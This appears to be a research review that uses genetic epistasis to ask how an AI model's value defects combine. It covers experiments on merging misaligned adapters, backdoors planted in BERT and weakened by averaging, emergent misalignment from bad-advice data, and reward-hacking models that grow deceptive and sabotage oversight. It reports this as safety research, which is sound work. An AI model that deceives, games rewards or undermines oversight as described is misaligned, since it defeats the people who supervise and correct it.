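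For example, let the first ten mutations have no effect on fitness, let each later one lower log fitness by 0.05, and let U be 1.25. In a large sexual population, the average individual has about U/0.05 = 25 mutations, with a standard deviation of 5. Ten mutations is three standard deviations below that average, so only about one individual in a thousand has so few. Synergy still raises the sexual population's mean fitness to exp(0.05 × 10) = 1.65 times that of clones, which would average 35 mutations. A cross or a fitted curve based on ordinary members of either population would not detect this synergy, because nearly all of them have more than ten mutations, and in that range every mutation has the same effect on log fitness.

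The comparison with clones requires an enormous population. The fittest class of clones, those with ten or fewer mutations, is about exp(−25) of the total, or one individual in 72 billion. A smaller clonal population would lose this class to Muller's ratchet. Sex would still be better in that case, but the reason would be drift. The population can be much smaller if the synergy only has to be undetectable among clones. In the same example, this requires U/0.05 to exceed about 9, where the fittest class is one individual in 8,100. Peck and colleagues accept that these conditions limit the benefit. The benefit is also large only when selection against each mutation is strong.

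The argument weakens the case against synergy but isn't evidence for it. Experiments could miss antagonism in the same way, if the first ten mutations reduce fitness more than the later ones. Elena and Lenski's ancestral strain was well adapted to its environment, but nobody knows how many harmful mutations it already had, so even their experiment might have started past the point where the fitness curve bends.

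### A default guess for a new system

The evidence from organisms supports starting from the assumption that epistasis between value defects averages zero but varies widely from pair to pair. Most random pairs of mutations in yeast do not interact detectably, while in bacteria some pairs of harmful mutations do several times the expected damage and others almost cancel out. For pairs of severe defects, it is reasonable to lean slightly towards expecting antagonism, given the results from bacteria, viruses and slow-growing yeast. Synergy is more plausible for defects that are mild on their own, particularly when each disables a backup for the function the other damages.

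This default is less reliable for AI models than for another microbe. Organisms have evolved for billions of years under mutation, and selection has shaped their safety margins and backups. Developers train models by a different process, so biology gives little reason to assume either kind of epistasis for value defects. The *E. coli* experiment does suggest how much data a useful estimate needs. If ε varied as much between pairs of defects as it did there (a standard deviation of 0.23), detecting an average of −0.05 at two standard errors would take about 85 independent pairs, even if each were measured perfectly.

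## Evidence from merging models with known defects

The most direct evidence on how value defects combine comes from merging two misaligned adapters, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. At half strength, the medical adapter alone causes almost no misbehaviour on general questions, but an equal merge of the two is nearly as misaligned as its parents. This looks like strong synergy, but it could also mean that both adapters have the same defect. Most other merging experiments show how defects and safeguards weaken as their doses fall, which provides little evidence about epistasis.

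### Two misaligned parents

Luca Zhou and Emanuele Rodolà describe the experiment in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used LoRA adapters that other researchers had released as test cases for emergent misalignment. The medical and financial adapters each came in versions for two models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Each adapter causes both narrow harm, meaning bad advice in the field it was trained on, and broad misalignment on unrelated subjects. To measure broad misalignment, Zhou and Rodolà repeatedly asked eight general questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. To measure narrow harm, they set the same questions in a hospital or a financial setting, so that "I feel bored" became a remark by someone waiting in a bank. Another language model judged the answers, using the standard scoring for misalignment. Without an adapter, both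 models scored zero on both sets of questions. A second judge from a different developer mostly agreed with the first, and a human annotator agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers.

The merges followed the formula

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_bad + λΔW_partner,

where ΔW is the weight change an adapter makes and λ is the partner's share of the merge. The bad adapter's dose is therefore 1 − λ. In one series of merges the partner was the other misaligned adapter. In another it was a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task, with its changes rescaled to be as large as the bad adapter's in each part of the network.

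The table shows how much broad misalignment remained. For the benign partner, 100% means the rate of the bad adapter alone, which appears to be the medical one. For the misaligned partner, 100% means the weighted mean of the two parents' rates.

| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
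| 20% | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 25% | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 30% | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 40% | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 60% | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

Diluting a misaligned adapter with a benign one is therefore very effective at reducing harm. No single exponent k fits the formula from the earlier illustration, in which harm at dose d is d^k, because k would have to be about 2.4 at a dose of 0.9 and 6.6 at a dose of one half. On Qwen, doses up to one half do almost no harm, and above that harm rises roughly linearly.

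Merging with another misaligned adapter largely prevents this dilution. In an equal mix, 95% of broad misalignment remains in Qwen and 92% in Llama, although each adapter is at only half its original strength.

### Synergy or a single defect?

If the two adapters had separate defects that did not interact, and each defect caused 1% of its full harm at half dose, an equal merge of the two would do about 2% as much harm as one parent. Zhou and Rodolà instead measured harm at 95% and 92% of the parent level.

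To express this as epistasis, we need a stand-in for fitness. Suppose that each parent misbehaves in 30% of its answers, and treat the chance of an acceptable answer as fitness. A half dose of either adapter then has a fitness of 0.997. On Qwen the merged pair misbehaves 28.5% of the time, so its fitness is 0.715 and

ε = ln 0.715 − 2 ln 0.997 ≈ −0.33.

This synergy is slightly stronger than that of the most synergistic pair of *E. coli* mutations in Elena and Lenski's experiment (−0.29). The value depends on how often the parents are assumed to misbehave, and would be about −0.10 if they did so in 10% of answers.

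The calculation also assumes that half a dose of the financial adapter does as little harm as half a dose of the medical one. Zhou and Rodolà do not tabulate that value, but they found that it takes more dilution to remove the financial adapters' broad misalignment. In merges with 25% of a random adapter, the financial adapter kept 87% of its broad misalignment on Qwen and 60% on Llama, while the medical adapter kept 38% and 36%.

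These figures give a rough upper limit on the harm the two half doses could do separately. If harm falls as the dose falls, half a dose of the financial adapter on Llama does at most as much harm as a full dose, which is 60%. Adding 1% for the medical adapter gives 61%, well short of the measured 92%. On Qwen, the same limit is 88%, too close to the measured 95% to rule out simple addition.

Even a large departure from additivity may not mean that two defects interact. If both adapters strengthen the same internal tendency, averaging them does not weaken it, because their mixing weights always sum to (1 − λ) + λ = 1. Broad misalignment should then stay near 100% for every λ, and it does stay between 83% and 96%.

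On this reading, a single curve relating dose to harm explains both series of merges. The small losses could come from the adapters changing the model in slightly different ways. On the Qwen curve for benign dilution, 83% corresponds to a dose of about 0.92, so the adapters would have to overlap heavily but not completely.

Geneticists use a similar comparison, called a complementation test, in which they cross two mutant lines to find out whether their recessive mutations damage the same gene. If the mutations are in different genes, the offspring inherits a working copy of each gene and is usually healthy. If they are in the same gene, the offspring has no working copy and is defective like its parents. The merged adapters resemble the second case, which suggests that both adapters carry the same defect and each contributes half of it. However, single broken copies of two different genes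 sometimes cause a defect together, and the same could be true of the adapters.

If the adapters had two separate defects, their interaction would have to make up for the reduced dose of each adapter at every mixing proportion. On Qwen, a 70% dose of the medical adapter leaves 37% of broad misalignment when merged with a benign partner and 83% when merged with the financial adapter. The financial adapter would have to add 46 percentage points at a 30% dose, and nearly all the harm not due to the medical adapter at a 50% dose. This is possible, but a single shared defect is a simpler explanation, and a more plausible one because Anna Soligo and colleagues found that misaligned fine-tunes share an internal direction.

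The experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations because the doses in every merge of the misaligned pair add up to one. It also measures only the behaviour that both parents share, and it does not show what happens when a model has both adapters at full strength. Their combined effect would be antagonistic if misbehaviour levels off above a total dose of one, because the second adapter would add little, and synergistic if misbehaviour keeps accelerating. Adapters that descendants inherit whole would combine at these higher doses, so the result provides little evidence about the epistasis that Kondrashov's argument needs.

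Repeatedly averaging a family of models brings each one close to the family's mean dose of a shared defect. Suppose the defect has little effect below a threshold dose. If 80% of the models start with the full defect, they all end up at a dose of 0.8 and, on the Qwen curve, have about 62% of the original misalignment. If 40% start with it, they all end up at 0.4 and look almost perfectly clean, but averaging has not purged the defect. Further misaligned fine-tuning could push this second family's mean dose above 0.6, and then all its models would start to misbehave at about the same time.

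### Narrow harm outlasts broad misalignment

Merging can also make a model look safer than it is, because it reduces narrow harm less than broad misalignment. When a benign adapter made up 40% of the merge, the medical adapter on Qwen kept 37% of its narrow harm but only 10% of its broad misalignment. A developer who tested such a model only on general questions might approve it, even though it would still give bad medical answers more than a third as often as before the merge.

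Zhou and Rodolà compared how well narrow harm and broad misalignment survived in all four adapters at seven mixing proportions. Narrow harm survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and broad misalignment did not survive significantly better in any. Two more benign partners, a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter, gave the same count on the Llama models. Most of the inconclusive comparisons were at the ends of the range, where dilution had barely begun or had already removed both behaviours.

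The difference seems to come from how the adapters store the two behaviours. Zhou and Rodolà deleted random entries from the adapters' weight changes, without merging in another adapter, and narrow harm again survived better in all 30 cases. They conclude that an adapter stores its narrow behaviour more redundantly, so the remaining entries can partly make up for the lost ones.

The deletion experiment is also evidence about whether a merge could separate a defect from the rest of an adapter. On Qwen, keeping a random 75% of the adapter's entries left 48% of broad misalignment, and keeping half left 1%. The corresponding figures for benign dilution were 51% and 1%. Random deletion therefore has about the same effect as lowering the dose, as we would expect if the defect is spread over many entries. Offspring that inherited different random halves of the entries would all be about equally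 misaligned, so selection would have little variation to act on.

However, some entries matter more than others. Keeping only the largest quarter preserved 74% of broad misalignment and 86% of narrow harm on Qwen, so merging methods that select entries by size can behave differently from random shuffling. Removing that quarter would probably damage other things the adapter had learned, because it contains many entries and the same ones support both kinds of harm.

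TIES-Merging removed broad misalignment faster than plain weighted averaging. With 10% of a benign adapter on Qwen, TIES-Merging left 48% of the misalignment, while averaging left 85%. It also left less of the trained behaviour, 66% compared with 85% for averaging. The trained behaviour in these adapters is harmful, but TIES-Merging might weaken a useful skill in the same way. DARE gave almost the same result as averaging, in line with the earlier calculation for widely spread defects.

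The benign partner's training can matter as well as the dose. The main experiments rescaled the partners, but Zhou and Rodolà also merged adapters at their natural size. With the mathematics adapter, narrow harm still outlasted broad misalignment. With the retrieval adapter, which strongly aligned the model, a 10% share removed both behaviours completely. The retrieval adapter therefore seems to correct the defect as well as dilute it.

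All these results come from adapters. Merging whole models also changes parts that adapters don't change, such as the layers that turn text into numbers and back. Zhou and Rodolà did not test whether the same patterns appear there.

### Can a merge create an ability its parents lack?

Some synergy might appear only when a model learns two tasks together. Zhou and Rodolà tested this with activation oracles, which are adapters trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. One parent oracle had learned to classify that activity, and another had learned to answer questions about hidden instructions. A third oracle had learned both tasks in a single training run.

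The oracles were tested on a task that none of them had trained for, discovering a secret word that another model had learned to conceal. Neither single-task parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time, but the jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time. Joint training therefore produced synergy, since this rate exceeds the sum of the parents' rates. Merging did not produce synergy, as the merged oracles succeeded between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time. The best of them was slightly better than either parent but well below the jointly trained oracle.

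The reason is that joint training changed the weights in a way that no weighted average of these parents could reproduce. The best weighted combination of the parents' changes captured only 37% of the joint oracle's change on Qwen3-8B, measured by squared size, and 30% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. On its own, the missing part scored zero on every secret word. When Zhou and Rodolà gradually added it to the best combination of the parents, success rose almost linearly to the joint oracle's 23.7%.

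This ability was useful, but a value defect might arise in the same way. Training one model on two harmful data sets could then produce a worse model than training a separate model on each and merging the two. Experiments that only test merging would miss this form of synergy.

Small models show a similar gap between joint training and merging. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, Navin Kumar R and Akhil P (2026) merged specialists derived from a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions. An average of four specialists kept 52% of the skill they had gained. Two models trained on all the data gained 120% and 116% as much skill as the specialists.

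Adding all four specialist changes at full strength kept only 42% of the gains and reduced general accuracy by nine percentage points. In a test of value defects at full strength, similar general damage from adding large weight changes might be mistaken for synergy between the defects.

Khan and colleagues also replaced one specialist with copies that differed only in the random seed used for training. This changed the share of skill kept after merging by up to 8 percentage points with averaging and up to 23 with the full-strength sum. Zhou and Rodolà's result for two misaligned parents comes from one pair of adapters on each model, so other training runs might give different values.

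Other researchers have found merged models that solve problems all their starting models failed. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over merged models. The final model solved 13.95% of such problems on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test, and 2.26% on a hard mathematics test. The ARC-C result is weak evidence of a new ability, because random guessing on four-option questions would get about 25% right. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the mathematics result, but that gain is very small.

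*Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) gives a clearer example. A finance model misread a table and a mathematics model produced irrelevant reasoning, but their merge read the right values and did the arithmetic correctly. The parents had complementary skills, and the task required both.

These successes are consistent with the oracle result, which shows only that merging failed to recreate one ability. They also suggest one way defects could be synergistic. If one parent is willing to give dangerous advice but incompetent, and the other is competent but unwilling, the merged model might be both willing and competent, although none of these studies tested this.

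### One bad parent and planted backdoors

Earlier experiments tested whether a flaw in one parent survives merging. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found that one misaligned model can compromise the safety of a merge with aligned models. Defects can therefore survive dilution, but because only one parent was defective, the result provides no evidence about the sign of epistasis.

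Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, found that merging weakens backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model and can set off with a trigger. They planted five different backdoors in copies of the language model BERT, trained the copies to classify film reviews, and averaged them with other models. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger was present, averaged over the five backdoors.

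| Model | Rate of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 95% |
| Averaged with one clean model | 51% |
| Averaged with three clean models trained on other reviews | 26% |
| All five backdoored models averaged together | 26% |
| Clean model alone | 18% |

A clean model gives the attacker's answer 18% of the time by mistake, so 18% is roughly the lowest rate merging could achieve. Averaging the five backdoored models brought the rate close to that level, even though none of them was clean. Averaging scaled the weight changes behind each backdoor to a fifth of their original size, and the other four models seem to have done little to restore the backdoor.

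Merging a backdoored model with four other backdoored models left about the same backdoor rate as merging it with three clean ones. This suggests little or no epistasis, because backdoors that strongly reinforced one another should have left a much higher rate in the first merge. The comparison is rough, since the clean models had been trained on different reviews and each backdoor's share was a fifth in the first merge and a quarter in the second.

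The backdoors, which responded to different triggers, faded when merged, while the broad misbehaviour produced by both the medical and financial adapters persisted. The shortcuts in *Fuse to Forget* also faded when only one parent had them and persisted when two did. All three experiments fit the rule that averaging keeps what the parents share, and explaining them doesn't require any interaction between different defects.

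The amount of training can also affect whether a flaw survives merging. Arora and colleagues averaged a backdoored model trained for nine passes through its data with a clean model trained for three. The attack still worked 67% of the time, clearly more often than in their other two-model combinations. Longer training probably changed the backdoored model's weights more, giving it a larger influence on the average.

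### Merging safety skills

Developers also merge models to combine good traits, and the results show whether safeguards survive. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two copies of the small model Gemma-3-1B-IT. One learned to grade medical prompts by how harmful they were, and the other learned to refuse prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the two with equal weight:

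| Model | Harm graded correctly | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Weight average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES-Merging | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

In the merged model, refusal survived and grading almost disappeared. The two weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, so they did not simply cancel out. But the refusal training had used about 29 times as many examples as the grading training, and its weight changes were four to five times as large in every layer.

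Choudhary and colleagues repeated the refusal training with as many examples as the grading model had used. The averaged model now refused 58.8% of attacks but still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. The difference in training set size therefore explains part of the imbalance, but grading was also more easily lost than refusal. Grading may need precise weight changes that even a small disturbance can upset.

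Both changes were safety skills, so the experiment is not evidence of synergy or antagonism between defects. But it suggests why one bad model might spoil a merge. If a defect's weight changes are much larger than a safeguard's, an equal average could keep the defect and lose the safeguard. Zhou and Rodolà's rescaling removed such differences in size, so their dilution curves may not predict what happens when developers merge adapters without rescaling.

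Khan and colleagues found that merging can also preserve safeguards less well than other skills. A model halfway between the ordinary fine-tune and a specialist kept 75% to 83% of the specialist's gain in three of the four skills, but only 33% of the gain in resisting instructions that an attacker had hidden in the text.

Merging can either restore or weaken a safeguard, depending on which parent has it. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning for a new task reduced the loss of safety that can follow such fine-tuning and improved performance on the task. The earlier model supplied the undamaged safeguard.

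*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes averaging aligned models with the unaligned base models they came from. Scores on a test of toxic text worsened as the base model's share grew, then levelled off near the base model's score. Scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that such a merged model is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. That argument assumes a merged model cannot be worse than both of the models it combines, which is not true for every kind of fault.

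Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one. They then compared merging these versions with training one model on the combined data. Training for honesty lowered harmlessness scores by 3.4% on Llama and 5.2% on Mistral. Training for harmlessness lowered honesty scores by 0.3% on Llama and 5.1% on Mistral.

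These conflicts are not epistasis, because each is a side effect of one change alone.

The honesty scores allow a rough comparison of joint and separate effects. On Llama, the five fine-tuned parents scored between 53.3 and 56.0, with a mean of 54.7, and the model made by averaging their weights scored 57.8, higher than any of them. On Mistral, the averaged model scored 60.6, which was above the parents' mean of 59.3, but it did not beat every parent and stayed below the 62.2 that the model scored before this training. Averaging also shrank each parent's weight changes to a fifth, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a smaller dose from any interaction, and it doesn't show the sign of epistasis among value defects.

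Merging did better than joint training in Yang and colleagues' comparison. On Llama, the average gain across the three traits was 15.0% with their merging method and 10.2% with the best data-mixing method. On Mistral, the gains were 3.4% and 1.5%. By contrast, joint training did much better than merging for activation oracles and for Khan and colleagues' specialists. Joint training may have an advantage when skills support one another and a disadvantage when the training data conflict.

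The merging method raised Llama's harmlessness score by 34.7%, mainly because the merged model became less cautious about harmless requests. The score averages a safety test with OR-Bench, which tests whether models needlessly refuse such requests. The OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the safety test score fell slightly, from 91.2 to 89.9.

### Faults that come from merging itself

A merged model may also have a fault it did not inherit from either parent. In *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge*, Qing, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used task arithmetic, TIES-Merging and a combination of DARE and TIES to align the models with different human preferences. Merging could make parts of a model's output degenerate even when overall performance seemed to improve.

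If merging damages a model's ability to write, it could distort a measurement of epistasis in either direction. When fitness includes the quality of a model's text, a merge of two defective models might do worse than predicted because of this damage, which would look like synergy between the defects. But misalignment rates leave out incoherent answers, so if a merge garbles mainly the answers that would have been misaligned, its misalignment rate falls and the defects look less synergistic than they are.

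Zhou and Rodolà checked whether their main comparison depended on the minimum coherence score they chose. Narrow harm significantly outlasted broad misalignment in 22 of 28 comparisons at their original minimum of 50, and again at 40 and 60. They did not run this check on the merges of two misaligned adapters, but nearly all the broad misalignment in those merges remained among the coherent answers, so garbled text cannot explain why it survived.

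## Evidence from training on several kinds of bad data at once

Developers can also combine defects by training one model on several kinds of bad data. In the main experiment of this kind, joint training made misaligned answers more probable than adding separately trained adapters did, which looks like synergy in training and antagonism in merging. However, the result reverses on a fuller version of the same measure, and models did not reliably give more bad answers as the training data became more varied. Other experiments vary the share of bad data in a training set and often find thresholds. These thresholds show how doses of one defect combine, but we can't infer from them how two different defects interact.

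### Joint training compared with adding adapters

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. Each adapter was trained on 230,447 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), split across one, two or four of these subjects. A model trained on all four therefore received a quarter as much bad medical advice as one trained on that alone.

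The main measure uses prewritten answers, so the models don't have to generate any text. Nadaf took 52 questions unrelated to the four subjects, each with at least one misaligned answer and an aligned answer of similar length. The score is how much fine-tuning raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the misaligned answers, measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7.

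Nadaf compared joint training with two baselines. For the first, Nadaf trained a separate adapter on each of the four subjects' examples from the mixture, then merged the adapters by adding them at full strength instead of averaging them. If learning about one subject did not affect learning about another, joint training would change the weights in about the same way as this sum. The second baseline was a model trained on the same total amount of harmless data, also of four kinds, because variety alone might affect the score.

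| Model | Rise for misaligned answers (nats) | Rise for aligned answers (nats) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, quarter budget | 108.6 | 67.3 | 41.3 |
| Medical only, quarter budget | 117.9 | 79.8 | 38.1 |
| Financial only, quarter budget | 122.8 | 78.5 | 44.2 |
| Sports only, quarter budget | 122.9 | 80.7 | 42.2 |
| Those four adapters added together | 115.6 | 62.1 | 53.5 |
| Joint training on all four | 128.2 | 83.9 | 44.4 |
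| Joint training on four harmless kinds | 115.2 | 77.2 | 38.0 |

Joint training raised the misaligned answers by 12.6 nats more than the merge did (interval 9.3 to 16.0) and by 13.0 nats more than harmless data did (8.5 to 17.5). The merge scored lower than three of its four adapters. Nadaf concludes that the four kinds of bad data reinforce one another during joint training, and that adding together the weight changes from separate training loses some of their effect.

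On Nadaf's account, fine-tuning changes the model's internal estimate of what kind of author it is imitating. Bad medical advice alone could come from someone who knows little medicine, but bad advice on four subjects suggests someone reckless in general. No adapter trained on a single subject reflects that combined evidence, so adding four such adapters together cannot supply it. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, joint training similarly gave the activation oracles an ability that no merge of the single-task versions reproduced.

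### Is the difference synergy?

Joint training scored higher than the merge, at 128.2 nats against 115.6, but that does not show synergy, which means exceeding the sum of the separate effects. The four single-subject scores add up to 472.2 nats, so by that standard joint training and the merge are both strongly antagonistic.

But that standard is too strict, because harmless data also raised the score by 115 nats. Most of the rise is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning, and the sum includes it four times. The effect also levels off early, since the model trained on a quarter of the financial data scored 122.8 and the one trained on four times as much scored 120.3.

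A rough correction is to subtract the harmless mixture's 115.2 nats from every score. The four single-subject effects then add up to 11.3 nats, compared with 13.0 for joint training and 0.4 for the merge. With this correction, joint training is close to additive and merging is strongly antagonistic. The correction is rough because Nadaf did not train models on a single kind of harmless data, and the general effect may differ between subjects.

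The results change when the measure includes the aligned answers. Fine-tuning on bad data made these more probable too, by 62 to 84 nats. The difference between the two increases measures how far the model has shifted towards preferring the misaligned answer. On this measure the merge scored higher than every other model in the table, and joint training scored 9.2 nats lower than the merge (5.4 to 12.9). Applying the same correction to this measure gives 13.8 nats for the separate effects, 6.3 for joint training and 15.5 for the merge, so merging looks roughly additive and joint training antagonistic.

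Nadaf chose the probability of the misaligned answers as the main measure before running the experiment, which rules out picking the more favourable result afterwards. But Nadaf could not explain why the aligned answers also became more probable. Fine-tuned models had written both answers in every pair, so further fine-tuning may make any answer in their style more probable. If so, the difference in probability between the two answers is the better measure, and by that measure the experiment gives no evidence of synergy in training.

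The effect is also small. At 12.6 nats, it is about a quarter of the 47.3 nats that Nadaf set before the experiment as the size that would matter, which was 40% of a typical single-subject effect. Training on financial and sports advice together scored 6.0 nats higher than the corresponding merge, but the two pairs that included code showed no interaction. The 6.0-nat gap comes more from a drop in the merge than from a gain in joint training. The jointly trained model scored 121.8, barely above the 121.2 for financial advice alone at half budget, while the merge scored 115.8.

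Nadaf also could not measure how thoroughly each model had learned its training task, so the jointly trained model may simply have learned more. All the results come from versions of one model.

### Bad answers the models actually gave

Nadaf also let the models answer questions freely, and another language model judged 670 answers from each model. The misalignment rate was 1.8% after training on code, 14.9% on medical advice, 29.9% on financial advice and 15.2% on sports advice. We can calculate ε from these rates, again treating the chance of an acceptable answer as fitness.

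| Training data | Misalignment predicted without interaction | Measured | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and medical | 16.5% | 17.6% | −0.01 |
| Code and financial | 31.1% | 41.0% | −0.16 |
| Financial and sports | 40.5% | 24.5% | +0.24 |
| All four | 50.3% | 26.9% | +0.39 |

Code and financial advice together look synergistic, while the mixture of all four subjects looks antagonistic and does slightly less harm than financial advice alone. These results are tentative, because the interval for code and financial advice (28.7% to 54.6%) includes the prediction, and the single-subject rates are just as uncertain. Nadaf found no reliable difference between the four-subject rate and the single-subject average of 15.4% (p = 0.15). The rate for the harmless mixture was only 1.0%, so the judged answers confirm that bad content matters more than variety.

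The mixtures also contained less of each kind of bad data, which could make them look antagonistic. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) suggests that the smaller amounts may not explain the whole shortfall. In its experiments, training on 5% of a bad-advice data set produced roughly as much misalignment as training on all of it, although 1% was too little. The mixtures could also look antagonistic if the different kinds of advice share a mechanism.

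Nadaf does not report judged rates for the merged models, so we do not know whether merging or joint training leads to more bad answers. The judged rates also do not support Nadaf's practical conclusion that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects makes misalignment worse.

Code may be a poor choice for testing interactions between defects in Qwen models, because the defect it causes may be too weak to reinforce another much. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5 models instead of using adapters. Insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment, whereas medical advice caused 21.7%, financial advice 13.9% and sports advice 6.4%. Nadaf instead found that financial advice was the most harmful, so the strength of each defect depends on the training method as well as the data.

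### How misalignment rises with the share of bad data

Researchers have also mixed bad data with good data in varying proportions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tunes of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples each. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but with coding examples it appeared only when 75% were insecure. An internal feature associated with toxic characters became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while measured misalignment was still zero.

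Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, also fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was incorrect. In coding, no mixture of correct and incorrect data affected misalignment. But they warn in their conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% bad data, which contradicts their own results, so their exact thresholds deserve little weight.

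A model's behavior can show a threshold for bad training data in one mode of use but not in another. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice with different shares of harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B became steadily worse as the share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, behaved like a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the same weights produced a steady decline. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide roughly half as much of the change as real reasoning did.

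Measured misalignment also depends on the questions asked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless chat. On the usual questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which made them resemble the training data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code.

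Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a remark about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. Mixing in good data had limited the defect to certain contexts without removing it.

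Some defects seem to need very little bad data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that 1% of misaligned examples in an ordinary fine-tuning task was enough to cause dishonest behaviour. The other studies measured broad misalignment rather than dishonesty, and used different tests, so the figures do not show that either defect is inherently easier to create.

The share of bad data and its absolute amount have different effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that 5% of a bad-advice set can be enough to cause misalignment when no good data is present. In a mixture of fixed size, good examples replace bad ones and can also counteract them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment from about 15% to 0.1%. The thresholds may therefore reflect good examples counteracting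 bad ones more than a shortage of bad ones.

Unrelated good data may be less effective at reducing misalignment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice, with or without additional ordinary chat data. Adding the chat data sometimes reduced misalignment slightly, but the subject of the bad advice affected it much more.

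### What a threshold says about epistasis

A threshold implies synergy between small doses of the same defect. Suppose that misbehaviour appears only when bad medical advice makes up more than 25% of a training set. Two models trained with a share of 15% would both behave well. If a share of 30% caused bad answers 10% of the time, doubling the dose would give

ε = ln 0.90 − 2 ln 1 ≈ −0.11.

We cannot use this calculation to predict how a model will behave when 15% of its data is bad medical advice and another 15% is bad financial advice. The model misbehaves if both strengthen one internal tendency, because the doses add up to 30%, but it behaves well if they create separate defects, each with its own threshold. The same pair of dose curves is compatible with both outcomes, because the curves describe only models trained on one kind of bad data.

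The apparent sign of epistasis between doses can also depend on the test. In the experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4o's misalignment with the coding instruction was 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and only 25.0% when it made up 90%. The first 20% caused most of the misalignment, which is antagonism. A threshold test on the same kind of defect would have suggested synergy. On some individual questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code increased, and repeated training runs confirmed that this was not noise.

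### Training in two distinct defects

The equivalent of the double-mutant test in bacteria would compare a model trained to have two defects with models trained to have one each. A limited literature search in December 2026 found no such experiment on two clearly different value defects, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task).

Nadaf's four subjects may not be different defects, since the experiment scored them all on one general kind of misbehaviour. A single score can hide important differences. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across eight models and 13 fine-tuning data sets. Models with similar overall rates could differ greatly in how often they showed each kind. In Kaplan's preliminary test, an overall score across seven traits did not change,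 although two of the traits clearly did.

Reward hacking seems to have distinct effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks scored zero for broad misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Reward hacking would therefore be useful to pair with a defect caused by bad advice.

Sycophancy and reward hacking also respond differently to further training. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods for training models to give consistent answers reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. This is probably because a model can agree with the user in the same way on every task, while cheating takes a different form in each one. If one model had both defects, such training might remove the reward hacking and strengthen the sycophancy. The experiments used separate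 models for the two defects, so they do not show whether either defect affects the other.

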